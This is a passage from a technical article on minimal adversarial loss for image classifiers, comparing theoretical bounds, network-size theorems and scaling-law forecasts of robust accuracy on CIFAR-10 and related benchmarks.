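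Even with one example, this classifier is robustly correct on its training data, but its robust loss on new data is nearly 1. The sample minimum is 0, much as on the sphere. Here, however, the population minimum is also practically 0, so more data would solve the problem, while on the sphere no amount of data would. A developer therefore cannot tell from a large generalisation gap and a sample minimum of 0 whether more data would help.

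### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues reported in 2020 that during adversarial training, the robust loss on test images first falls and then rises, while the loss on training images keeps falling. They found that stopping training early, at a point chosen using a separate set of images, improved robustness about as much as most of the newer training methods of the time.

The gap to the minimum can therefore be an unreliable measure of progress. The sample minimum is fixed during training, so the gap on the training set keeps shrinking after the network starts to get worse on new images. One saved copy of a network may be closer to the minimum than another but less robust.

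A similar mismatch appears in the activation-function experiment on MNIST. Choosing the network closest to the minimum would have meant choosing leaky ReLU over ReLU, although leaky ReLU's test loss was about 50% higher.

In 2021, Bhagoji and colleagues listed several techniques that researchers had combined with adversarial training to improve it, including early stopping, careful tuning of weight decay (which penalises large weights), averaging or perturbing the weights during training, and using additional data. More data, whether collected or generated, usually lowers a network's robust loss on new images. On average, it also raises the sample minimum or leaves it unchanged. The gap between a network's test loss and the sample minimum can therefore shrink partly because the minimum computed from less data was too low.

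## From all classifiers to networks that can be trained

If two positive examples are at 0 and 10, a negative example is at 5, and the attacker has a budget of ε = 1, the three neighbourhoods do not overlap, so the minimal adversarial loss is 0. But a model with a single cut-off and one label on each side gets at most two of the three examples right, even without an attacker. The lowest loss such a model can reach is 1/3, for example by labelling everything positive. The gap grows with more examples. With 101 examples spaced 5 apart and alternating labels, the minimal adversarial loss is still 0, while the best single cut-off has a loss of 50/101, or almost 1/2.

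The minimum can therefore be very loose for a particular class of models. It would be a much worse guide if it were loose for every class that a developer could train, but for the three points it is not loose for networks with two ReLU units. The function |x − 5| − 2.5 is positive throughout the neighbourhoods of 0 and 10 and negative throughout the neighbourhood of 5. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so two of them can compute |x − 5| as ReLU(x − 5) + ReLU(5 − x).

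### Why some network attains the minimum on any finite sample

With two classes, some hard classifier attains the minimum. Among the examples that it classifies correctly under attack, no positive example's neighbourhood overlaps a negative example's. These neighbourhoods are closed and bounded, and there are finitely many of them, so the smallest distance g between a positive and a negative neighbourhood is greater than zero.

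Now let h(x) be the distance from x to the nearest negative neighbourhood minus the distance to the nearest positive one. This function is continuous, and it is at least g on every positive neighbourhood and at most −g on every negative one. By the universal approximation theorem, a large enough ReLU network can stay within g/2 of h throughout a bounded region. Its output then has the correct sign on all these neighbourhoods, so its robust 0-1 loss equals the sample minimum.

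With three or more classes, the best classifier may have to split its probability between classes, but a similar construction works. For each example v, take a function that equals q_v on the neighbourhood of v and falls continuously to zero just outside it. If the fall is steep enough, examples whose neighbourhoods had no common input still have none after this widening. At every input, the largest values for the different classes therefore still add up to at most 1. This gives a continuous soft classifier that attains the minimum, and networks can approximate it as closely as we like.

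So on a finite sample, the expressiveness gap is zero if the model class includes networks of every size. But the argument doesn't settle the points that are really in dispute. It gives no useful limit on how large the network must be, which can be enormous if g is small, and no reason to think that training will find the right weights or that the network will do well on new images.

### Separation in image data

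Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that robust and accurate classifiers exist for common image datasets. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. Of the datasets in the table below, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains images from some of the classes in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The last column is half the smallest training distance, which is the smallest budget at which two training images of different classes can be perturbed into the same image.

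| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | First collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.09 |

The figures leave out a few images. For example, SVHN contains the same image twice with different labels, so its exact minimum is slightly above zero at every budget.

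Yang and colleagues then proved that if any two classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly robust at budget r. This classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. An example of class y starts at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. After an attacker moves it by r, it is at most r from class y and at least r from every other class, so class y is still at least as near as any other. Dividing the distances by r gives a function that is locally Lipschitz with constant 1/r, meaning that near the data each output changes by at most 1/r per unit of distance.

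The theorem covers every image the distribution can produce, but the measurements cover only samples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they expect high robust accuracy on the test sets because images close to another class seem to be rare. The coin flips on a sphere show that this doesn't follow. Test points there are also far from every training point of the other class, yet no classifier has an expected accuracy above one half on them. A test image can be far from the wrong class without being close to the right one. The classifier in the theorem avoids this problem only because it is defined using the full extent of each class, including the parts that the training set misses.

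Yang and colleagues also built proof-of-concept networks with high accuracy and robustness on some of the datasets. They concluded that networks can implement such classifiers, and that the remaining question is how to train them.

Their training experiments help locate the difficulty. The table gives robust losses on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, calculated from the reported accuracies. Dropout switches off random units during training to improve generalisation.

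| Training method | Training loss | Test loss | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.066 | 0.565 | 0.499 |
| TRADES | 0.088 | 0.514 | 0.427 |
| TRADES with dropout | 0.212 | 0.477 | 0.265 |

No training images collide at this budget, so the minimal training loss is zero and the network's training loss equals its gap to the minimum. Adversarial training left a gap of only 0.066. The attack used only ten steps of projected gradient descent, so the true training loss may be higher. Even so, most of this network's test loss seems to come from a failure to generalise, unlike that of the three-class network of Dai and colleagues, which failed on its own training images at larger budgets.

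Dropout increased the gap to the minimum from 0.088 to 0.212 but lowered the test loss. It narrowed the generalisation gap by 0.162, but 0.124 of that came from a worse fit to the training images. As with the activation functions on MNIST, the network closer to the minimum was less robust.

On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, by contrast, TRADES reached 98.7% robust test accuracy with an ordinary convolutional network. Unless the attack missed many errors, models that are easy to train come close to the minimal adversarial loss in this setting, even on new images.

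### How large a network has to be

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, agreed that image classes are well separated but doubted that networks of practical size can exploit this separation. They treated the training set and unseen data separately.

Their result for the training set is encouraging. If there are N examples with d features each, and the budget is less than a quarter of the smallest distance between the two classes, then some ReLU network with about Nd weights, up to logarithmic factors, has zero robust training loss. They also proved that a network needs at least on the order of √(Nd) weights to achieve this for every such dataset. Given the distances in the first table above, the usual budgets meet the condition for every dataset except SVHN, where a quarter of the distance is 0.024.

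For the full CIFAR-10 training set, Nd is about 150 million and √(Nd) about 12,000. For the 3,000 images of planes, birds and ships, Nd is about 9 million, fewer than the tens of millions of weights in the network that Dai and colleagues trained. The theorem does not specify the constants, and its network is far wider than a standard one. Still, a shortage of weights does not obviously explain that network's failure at budgets small enough for the theorem to apply.

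For unseen data, Li and colleagues proved that some separated classes require networks whose size grows exponentially with d, even if a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly when there is no attacker. In their proof, they place a grid of points on a flat sheet through the middle of a d-dimensional cube and give each point an arbitrary label. They then move the positive points slightly above the sheet and the negative ones slightly below it, so the sheet separates the classes.

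An attacker can push every point back onto the sheet, where a classifier has only the grid positions to go by, and their labels are arbitrary. A network architecture that can be robust for every labelling must therefore be able to label the grid points in every possible way. The largest number of points for which an architecture can do this is its VC dimension, which grows only polynomially with the number of weights. The number of grid points grows exponentially with d, so the number of weights must too. Li and colleagues extended the argument to classifiers that may get a small share of the points wrong, and to every parametric model whose VC dimension is at most polynomial in its number of parameters.

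The theorem shows that separation alone does not make robust classification feasible, but its hard cases are nothing like photographs. If the classes are as far apart as in CIFAR-10, the grid has four positions along each of 3,071 axes, and the label at one position is unrelated to the label at the next. No learner could predict the labels of positions it had not seen, however large its network. Image classes have regularities that people use to recognise new photographs, and a network might use them too.

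Li and colleagues also considered data on a k-dimensional surface within the space of all images, with k as the effective dimension. The required size is then exponential in k (up to a factor of log d in the exponent) instead of d. In this setting, however, the attacker must stay on the surface, while real attacks can add noise that no natural image contains. The lower bound on network size also becomes uninformative for MNIST. It is of the order of

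(D√(d/k))^(−k/2)

where D is the distance between the classes. With D = 0.737, d = 784 and the estimate of k ≈ 10 that Li and colleagues cite, this is less than one weight.

Li and colleagues conjecture that robust test accuracy is low because networks have limited expressive power, not because training algorithms are poor. Yang and colleagues had blamed training methods. On CIFAR-10, networks can fit the training images robustly but fail on new ones, which is compatible with either explanation and also with a lack of data. If more data or better regularisation made the same architecture much more robust, its expressive power cannot have been what limited it before.

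### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, related a network's size to its smoothness. Suppose that a model with p parameters fits n noisy labels more closely than the noise level, which is the error that even the best predictor would have on average. Its Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which its output changes, must then be at least of the order of

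√(nd / p)

A model therefore needs about nd parameters to fit the data smoothly, while about n parameters can be enough to fit it at all.

The proof assumes isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function of a random input is nearly always close to its average. Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on spheres have this property in high dimensions. A function with Lipschitz constant L has a chance of at most about exp(−nd/L²) of matching n random labels, because it cannot be clearly positive on a large share of inputs and clearly negative on another large share. A model with p parameters of bounded size can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/L².

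Points on the sphere with coin-flip labels meet these assumptions. With 2,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, a model with 2,000 parameters that fits the labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least about 32, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. With about 2 million parameters, a model can place a smooth bump on each example and keep the Lipschitz constant low.

But the law applies only to models that fit the noise in their training labels, and fitting that noise smoothly has no value, since no classifier can predict the noise in new labels. Bubeck and Sellke point out that developers could avoid the law's conclusion by stopping training once the loss reaches the noise level. The law therefore helps to explain why small networks may miss the sample minimum when some labels are noisy, but it does not imply that robustness on new images requires nd parameters. It also concerns the network's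 steepest slope anywhere, while robust loss depends only on the network's behaviour near the examples.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with real data in what they call a highly speculative discussion. They replaced the number of pixels with a smaller effective dimension and estimated that a robust network for MNIST needs between 1 million and 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments by Madry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST had jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, at a time when robust networks had at most about a billion.

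The ImageNet figure depends heavily on the effective dimension. They assumed a value about a hundred times smaller than the pixel count of 200,000, but also cite an estimate of about 40. With 14 million images, an effective dimension of 40 would give about 560 million parameters, which robust networks already had. (They argue that the relevant dimension may be higher than such estimates, because it also depends on how far the data spread out.)

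The factor of d also depends on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a weaker bound of √(n/p) for arbitrary distributions, so a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough for some data. The original theorem uses squared error, but *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes an extension by Das and colleagues to a broad family of losses, including the common ones for classification.

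### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

Even if a small robust network exists, finding it may take too much computation. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why classifiers are vulnerable. There may be no robust classifier, finding one may require too much data or too much computation, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet.

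They constructed a task in which the obstacle to robustness is computation. An ordinary classifier is easy to learn, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to find a robust one. But no efficient algorithm can find a robust classifier if it accesses the data only through statistical queries, which return slightly inaccurate averages over the data. Many standard methods fit this description, including stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train networks. The construction hides two well-separated classes in a few random directions of a high-dimensional Gaussian cloud. Many of the averages a learner might check are the same as for a plain Gaussian, so they do not reveal those directions.

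*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives a simpler example. The two classes are random n-bit strings and the outputs of a pseudo-random generator, a program that expands a random seed of n/2 bits into n bits that look random. The generator can produce only a tiny share of all n-bit strings, so a classifier that compares an input with every possible output is almost always right, even if an attacker changes a fixed share of the bits. The minimal adversarial loss is therefore practically 0. But if the generator is secure, no efficient program can do noticeably better than guessing, even without an attacker.

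In this example, the population minimum is far below the loss of every classifier anyone could run. This is consistent with the argument about finite samples, because a network that memorised a sample would still do no better than guessing on new strings.

They then modified the example so that an efficient robust classifier exists but is infeasible to learn. Their generator uses the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can recognise its outputs quickly, but a learner who sees only labelled strings cannot, assuming a standard cryptographic problem is hard. Adding one feature that reveals the label makes ordinary classification easy, but the attacker can erase that feature.

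Like the grid of Li and colleagues, these tasks combine an easy but fragile feature with a robust signal that is extremely hard to use. Photographs may have fragile features too, but nobody designed them to hide their content. People recognise slightly altered photographs almost instantly, so an efficient robust classifier probably exists for many image tasks. These theorems don't settle whether gradient descent can find one from labelled images.

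*Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) gives a less extreme version of this explanation for ordinary training. It argues that networks that minimise their training loss learn simple features that are easy to fit and do not learn more complex robust ones. Adversarial training penalises fragile features, so this argument does not by itself explain why adversarially trained networks also fall short.

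### Minima for narrower classes

A bound that covers only the models a developer might use would be more informative than R*. Researchers have derived such bounds for a few classes of models.

The 2023 bounds of Bhagoji and colleagues for networks with fixed first layers come from a conflict graph of collisions between features, and hold for every classifier that uses those features. If the features are a linear function of the image and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of ε, two images collide when the difference between them, after removing the part that does not affect the features, is at most 2ε long. For example, the points (0, 0) and (1, 10) first collide at a budget of about 5 when both coordinates are features, but at 0.5 when only the first is.

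For nonlinear layers, a search may miss collisions, which makes the bound lower than it could be but still valid. The bound applies to one set of weights, so a high value shows that those weights discard information a robust classifier needs, but doesn't show that the architecture is inadequate. Bhagoji and colleagues used the bounds to compare how well different training methods produce robust features.

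For linear classifiers, one can compute the minimal robust cross-entropy directly. With labels y = ±1, a score of w·x + b and the same dual norm as in the Gaussian example, the robust cross-entropy of an example is

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖\* − y(w·x + b)))

This function is convex in w and b, so standard solvers can minimise its average over the training set. The optimisation gap of a linear model is therefore practically zero, and any remaining gap to the minimum over all classifiers is an expressiveness gap. García Trillos and García Trillos cite other architecture-specific results for linear classifiers and neural networks.

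Smooth classifiers have a computable minimum as well. Suppose there are two classes, and the probability that a classifier gives to the positive class may change by at most L per unit of distance. The linear program for R* then needs only one change. Instead of the edge constraints, every pair of examples u and v from opposite classes must satisfy

q_u + q_v ≤ 1 + L · max(0, ‖u − v‖ − 2ε)

The last factor is the distance between the two neighbourhoods, and the probability can change by at most L times that distance between them. Conversely, for any values that satisfy the constraints, there is a classifier that achieves them. Each positive example u defines a function that equals q_u on the neighbourhood of u and decreases at rate L outside it. At each input, the classifier outputs the largest value of these functions, or zero if they are all negative.

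For the three points at 0, 5 and 10, neighbouring intervals are 3 apart. The minimum is 0 if L is at least 1/3, and about 0.13 if L = 0.2. In CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, the neighbourhoods of images from different classes are at least 0.15 apart, so a classifier with L of about 6.7 can have zero robust loss on the training images. Requiring this much smoothness does not raise the minimum, but a network of a given size may be unable to represent the classifier.

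Smoothness is also useful in practice because it provides certificates. If no output changes by more than the input does, and the highest output exceeds the others by more than 2ε, then no attack of size up to ε can change the predicted class. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) uses networks with this kind of smoothness to measure certified accuracy, and concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise.

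García Trillos and García Trillos also consider an attacker who has no fixed budget but faces a gradual penalty like Kim and Kwon's, which subtracts 1/τ from the attacker's gain for each unit moved. Under cross-entropy, they found an optimal classifier whose probabilities change by at most 1/τ per unit of distance, so a developer could consider only classifiers this smooth without raising the minimum. If V is the minimum against this attacker, the same classifier has a robust cross-entropy of at most V + ε/τ against an ordinary attacker with budget ε, because the penalty for any move within that budget would be at most ε/τ. V itself is not a bound for the ordinary attacker, because the two problems measure different losses.

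### Telling an expressiveness gap from an optimisation gap

Finding weights with a lower adversarial loss for the same architecture is enough to prove that a network has an optimisation gap. Bhagoji and colleagues did this for ResNet-18 on Fashion-MNIST using soft labels. A proof-of-concept network with the same architecture would also be enough, even if the method used to construct it is useless in practice. The lower loss must hold up under a strong attack or, better, be certified.

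Failing to find better weights does little to show that none exist. Proving an expressiveness gap requires a lower bound on the loss that holds for every setting of the weights. Such bounds exist for single cut-offs and linear models. For large networks, the theorems about size apply to the worst datasets of a given kind, and the bounds for fixed features apply to particular weights, so neither gives the lowest robust loss of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

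A developer could instead test the optimiser on data for which the architecture's minimum loss is known. They could take a trained network, keep only the images on which it is certified robust, and replace the labels with the classes it predicts. The architecture can reach zero robust loss on these images, because the original network does. If a new network with the same architecture is trained on them from random weights and does not reach zero, the remaining loss is entirely an optimisation gap. If it does reach zero, that is weaker evidence of an expressiveness gap on the original data, because the selected images may be easier to fit.

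Varying the size of the network is less conclusive, as the three wide residual networks of Dai and colleagues showed. A larger network may have a lower training loss only because it is easier to optimise, even though the smaller one had enough capacity. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn discuss an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues in which networks had to tell apart points on two spheres with the same centre and different radii. The networks had adversarial examples at most points, although a single cut-off on the distance from the centre solves the task robustly. The failure therefore came from the choice of network or its training, not from the data.

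## Where scaling experiments put the ceiling

Developers can also forecast robust accuracy from trained networks alone. They train networks of different sizes on different amounts of data, fit a curve to the results, and extend it to networks that nobody has trained. If the curve levels off, that level is a forecast of the best accuracy the training method can reach. The curve reflects every gap that contributes to the loss on new images, so they do not need to know how large each gap is.

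Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) had earlier looked for limits without fitting a curve. For *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, they trained more than 150 networks, mainly on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). They varied the training loss, network size, activation function, amount of extra data and other factors. By combining the best choices, they raised the record for robust test accuracy from 53.74% to 57.20% using only the CIFAR-10 training images, and from 59.53% to 65.88% with 500,000 extra photographs. They described these results as current limits and thought that going further might take fundamentally new techniques.

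### Fitting a scaling law

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted a formula for the same dataset and budget. They varied three things:

- The number of parameters, N, ranged from 6 million to 316 million across eight wide residual networks.
- The number of training images, D, ranged from 5 million to 100 million. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used image generators to make new ones, and the networks saw almost every image only once.
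- The quality of the generated images varied across seven generators. They measured it by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower is better, and their generators ranged from 35.54 to 1.65.

The compute is about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations. Adversarial training takes about nine times as much compute per image as ordinary training, mostly because of the ten attack steps.

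Their main formula for the loss on attacked test images is

L = A / N^α + B(1 + FID)^ζ / D^β + E(1 + FID)^ε

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the number of images grows. The third term depends only on image quality. With unlimited parameters and unlimited images of perfect quality, the loss would be E.

They fitted the terms for size to 40 training runs with one generator, then used three other generators to fit the effect of quality. This gave A = 6.69, B = 9.89, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ε = 0.16, ζ = −0.28 and E = 0.48. The formula also predicted the losses for two generators they had left out of the fit.

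L is the TRADES loss, which combines performance on clean and attacked images, so they needed another step to get an accuracy. Among their trained networks, the relationship was close to a straight line:

robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 L

At L = 0.48, the ceiling is about 90%. With the best generator available, the third term is 0.56 and the ceiling is about 84%.

The formula can also break down a particular network's errors. Their largest network had 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million generated images, both more than in any run used for the main fit.

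| Source of error | Loss | Percentage points of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Limited network size | 0.059 | 4.4 |
| Limited number of images | 0.075 | 5.6 |
| Imperfect generated images | 0.081 | 6.1 |
| Remaining loss, E | 0.480 | 10.2 |

The predicted accuracy is 73.7%, and the network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack. The prediction was close, but agreement this exact is partly luck. The formula describes accuracy under a weaker attack, where accuracy is usually about one point higher, and the network also trained on some real images and saw many of the generated ones more than once.

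The formula also implied that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images. It reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network.

Further gains would take far more compute. Halving the first two terms together takes several hundred times as much. At 10²⁵ operations, about 7,000 times what the best network used, the forecast is only about 80% with an existing generator. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited perfect images, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

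### How much the ceiling depends on the formula

The constant E gives the formula its ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a simple power law without a constant, using the lowest loss at each level of compute. At 10²⁵ operations and for the same generator, the power law gives a loss of 0.50 (about 88% accuracy) and the formula with the constant gives 0.61 (about 80%). The power law's loss is already below 0.56, the lowest the formula allows for that generator with any amount of compute. The researchers regard their approaches as broadly in agreement, and the approaches do agree on how to divide compute between parameters and images, but not on where accuracy levels off.

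A third formula, which they designed to handle poor-quality images better, gives E = 0.52 and a ceiling of 87%.

The 90% figure also depends on two other extrapolations. No generator had an FID below 1.65, and extrapolating from there to zero raises the ceiling by six percentage points. The straight line relating loss to accuracy was fitted to networks with accuracies far below 90%. It cannot hold at low enough loss, because it gives an accuracy of 126% at zero loss.

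Even if the ceiling is right for this training method, E is not an estimate of the population minimum, because some of it could come from the architecture, the optimiser, or the compromise between clean and robust accuracy in TRADES. A different method might remove that part.

### The human study

Bartoldson and colleagues then tested whether the remaining errors were due to the networks. They showed three members of their team and GPT-4 the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Each chose one of the ten classes for each image and rated their confidence as low or high. Afterwards, the three people classified the clean versions.

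On average, the people correctly classified about 64% of the attacked images, 25% lower than for the clean ones. GPT-4 correctly classified 44%. If the people classified the other 7,371 test images perfectly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, very close to the fitted ceiling.

Some attacked images no longer looked like their original class. One horse, for example, looked like a dog. Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same wrong choice, and the rest showed no clear object.

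They concluded that the ℓ∞ attack is a flawed test, because a network loses accuracy for not giving the original label even when that label no longer fits the image. They proposed removing these invalid images from the benchmark. On the remaining 9,273 images, their network scores 79.49% and the average person would score 96.46%. They also found that the weaker attack used in training can produce invalid images, so adversarial training may sometimes teach a network the wrong class.

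The study is good evidence that some attacks at this budget change what people see. It is weaker support for a ceiling of 90%, for several reasons:

- People got more than a tenth of the clean versions wrong as well. Roughly a third of the ten-point human shortfall would therefore have been there without an attack.
- The attack targeted the network, not the people. An attack designed to fool people could lower their accuracy further, as Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge.
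- The images depend on which network the attacker chose. Earlier research by Gaziv and colleagues found that people are more easily fooled by attacks on robust networks, so the human figure might fall as networks improve.

The third point also affects the proposed benchmark. The best network got all 727 removed images wrong, because the study included only that network's errors. Removing them was bound to raise its score, while a different network might have classified some of them correctly. A fair comparison would need invalid images that were not drawn from one network's errors.

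### Later results

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that evaluates networks with AutoAttack and lowers their scores if someone finds a stronger attack. The table shows some of its CIFAR-10 results at 8/255.

| Year | Network | Extra training images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 44.04% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | None | 57.14% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 500,000 photographs | 65.87% |
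| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated | 66.10% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 73.71% |

The 2020 results show how an extrapolation can fail. Without extra images, Gowal and colleagues reached 56.82% with 186 million parameters and 57.14% with 267 million. A developer who extrapolated from network size alone could easily have put the ceiling just below 60%. A year later, the same architecture reached 66.10% with generated images, which required no new photographs. The developer's extrapolation would not have accounted for generated data.

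The forecast from 2024 has held up better so far. In April 2026, 73.71% was still the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench. MeanSparse, which modifies a network's features after training, had scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.10%. The lack of progress fits the prediction that further gains would be slow and expensive. It may also mean that few groups have been willing to pay for larger training runs, and it is weak evidence about the 90% figure, which is 16 points away.

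Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They used a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another. They measured the accuracy themselves, and the result is not on the RobustBench list. They also varied size and training time separately. An epoch here is probably the usual 50,000 images.

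| Vision transformer | Epochs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base size | 2,000 | 71.31% |
| Large | 2,000 | 72.17% |
| Base size | 6,000 | 72.52% |
| Large | 10,000 | 74.97% |

The large transformer has about as many parameters as the WideResNet that held the record in 2023. For a WideResNet of that size, the formula from Bartoldson and colleagues gives about 73% after 500 million new images. The transformer scored about two points higher, although it trained repeatedly on only 50 million generated images. So the curve for WideResNets does not limit other architectures. The transformer's result is below the fitted ceiling of 84% for existing generators, so it does not refute that ceiling.

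The record is less clear for ImageNet at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a Swin-L network, another kind of transformer, as first on RobustBench. *VanillaBench* (2026) gives 62.12% for a Swin-L with MeanSparse, among networks with robust accuracies from 26% to 64%. That figure needs some caution because, besides the reduction on CIFAR-10, a stronger attack lowered a MeanSparse score from 44.78% to 42.25% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, according to RobustBench.

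### Other scaling studies

An earlier study, *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), also found that larger networks did not bring proportionate gains in robustness. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reads both vision studies as evidence that scale alone is not a full solution. It adds that attackers can also increase their compute, so a comparison at a fixed level of attack may not hold once they do.

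Another study comes to a more optimistic conclusion, but it measures something else. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) relates the attack success rate, in percent, to the number of parameters x:

attack success rate = 141.18 − 13.39 log₁₀ x

Each tenfold increase in parameters lowers the success rate by about 13 points. This trend cannot continue past about 35 billion parameters, where the rate would reach zero. The success rate cannot be compared with robust accuracy under AutoAttack, because it is an average over random perturbations, masks and image corruptions, not a measure of the worst input in a neighbourhood.

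Scaling laws may be more reliable for forecasting how much compute a given level of robustness requires than for locating a ceiling. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how much compute adversarial training needs to bring the success rate of a strong attack below 10% on language models trained to recognise spam. When the largest model was left out of the fit, the compute it needed fell within the fit's 95% prediction interval. The required compute grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.6, more slowly than the compute used for the original training. These results apply only to the training attack used in the fit. With a weaker training attack, no model of any size reached the target.

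*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) explores using compute to run a model instead of to train it, mostly with smaller models that handle both images and text. The CIFAR-10 formula has no term for compute used to run a model, so it cannot predict how much robustness this might add.

### Two forecasts for one task

The minimum and the fitted curves give very different figures for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Source of the figure | Robust accuracy |
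|---|---|
| Sample minimum | Up to 100% |
| Fitted ceiling with perfect generated images | 87–90% |
| Fitted ceiling with the best existing generator | 84% |
| Forecast for 10²⁵ operations with an existing generator | 80% |
| Best result on RobustBench | 73.71% |

The sample minimum is zero because no training images of different classes collide at this budget. It was also zero in 2018, when the best network in the table above scored 44%, and it will still be zero if someone reaches 85%, so it cannot show how quickly accuracy will improve or where it will stop. The fitted curve is much more useful to a developer deciding whether to pay for a larger network or more data, because it is based on the accuracy of trained networks on unseen images.

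The best argument for the minimum is that a new training method cannot make it wrong, whereas it can make a fitted curve wrong. A curve fitted in 2020 could not have accounted for generated images, and the 2024 curve does not account for transformers. The minimum also helps in interpreting a plateau, because a minimum of zero means that collisions between the training images are not the cause. Neither a fitted plateau nor errors by three people can establish the claim by Bartoldson and colleagues that "perfect robustness is impossible".

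When the perturbation budget is large enough to make some images from different classes identical, developers can check a fitted curve against the minimum loss. If the population minimum is at least 0.15, robust accuracy cannot exceed 85%, so a forecast of 90% must be wrong, however well the curve fits the networks trained so far.

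## What minimal adversarial loss leaves out of robustness

Suppose a developer trained a network whose robust loss equalled the minimum, even on new images, and the minimum was close to zero. The network would still give an image its original label after almost any change within the budget. But it could fail against a different attacker, or keep a label that the change had made wrong.

### One norm and one budget

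A minimal adversarial loss is specific to a dataset and an attacker. For the cats and horses in CIFAR-10, it is zero for budgets up to about 4 in the ℓ2 norm and up to at least 0.2 in the ℓ∞ norm. A classifier that attains the minimum for one norm does not necessarily attain it for the other.

Trained networks can have little robustness to anything beyond the attack used in training. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding by Madry and colleagues that a network trained on MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 has very little robustness at 0.4. The minimal adversarial loss for the digits 3 and 7 is zero at both budgets, so a developer could not have used it to predict this drop. The paper also cites several studies in which greater robustness to one kind of small perturbation came with less robustness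 to others.

Even if the minimum adversarial loss is zero under each of two norms, no single classifier may resist both attacks. Suppose a positive example is at (0, 0) and a negative one is at (2.1, 1.6). An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 1 cannot move them to the same point, because their first coordinates differ by more than 2. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1.3 cannot do so either, because the examples are 2.64 apart, which is more than twice the budget. But an attacker who may use either kind of change can move the positive example to (1, 1) within the ℓ∞ budget, and the negative one to the same point with an ℓ2 change of 1.25. If the two examples are equally likely, the minimum loss against this attacker is 1/2.

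The definition of R* allows for this, since a neighbourhood can be any set of inputs. A developer who expects both attacks can combine the two neighbourhoods, look for overlaps and solve the same linear program, but they cannot compute a minimum for attacks they have not thought of. Making the neighbourhood very large does not solve this, because it may then contain inputs whose true class is different.

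### Changes that alter the true class

Robust loss compares the classifier's prediction with the original label, assuming that no change within the budget alters the true class. Tramèr and colleagues tested this assumption on MNIST. They call a changed input an invariance-based adversarial example if its true class has changed but the classifier's prediction has not.

To make such examples, the researchers took a test digit, found the closest digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used it as a guide for altering the original. They did this for 100 test digits under the ℓ∞ norm and 100 under ℓ0, which counts the pixels changed. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

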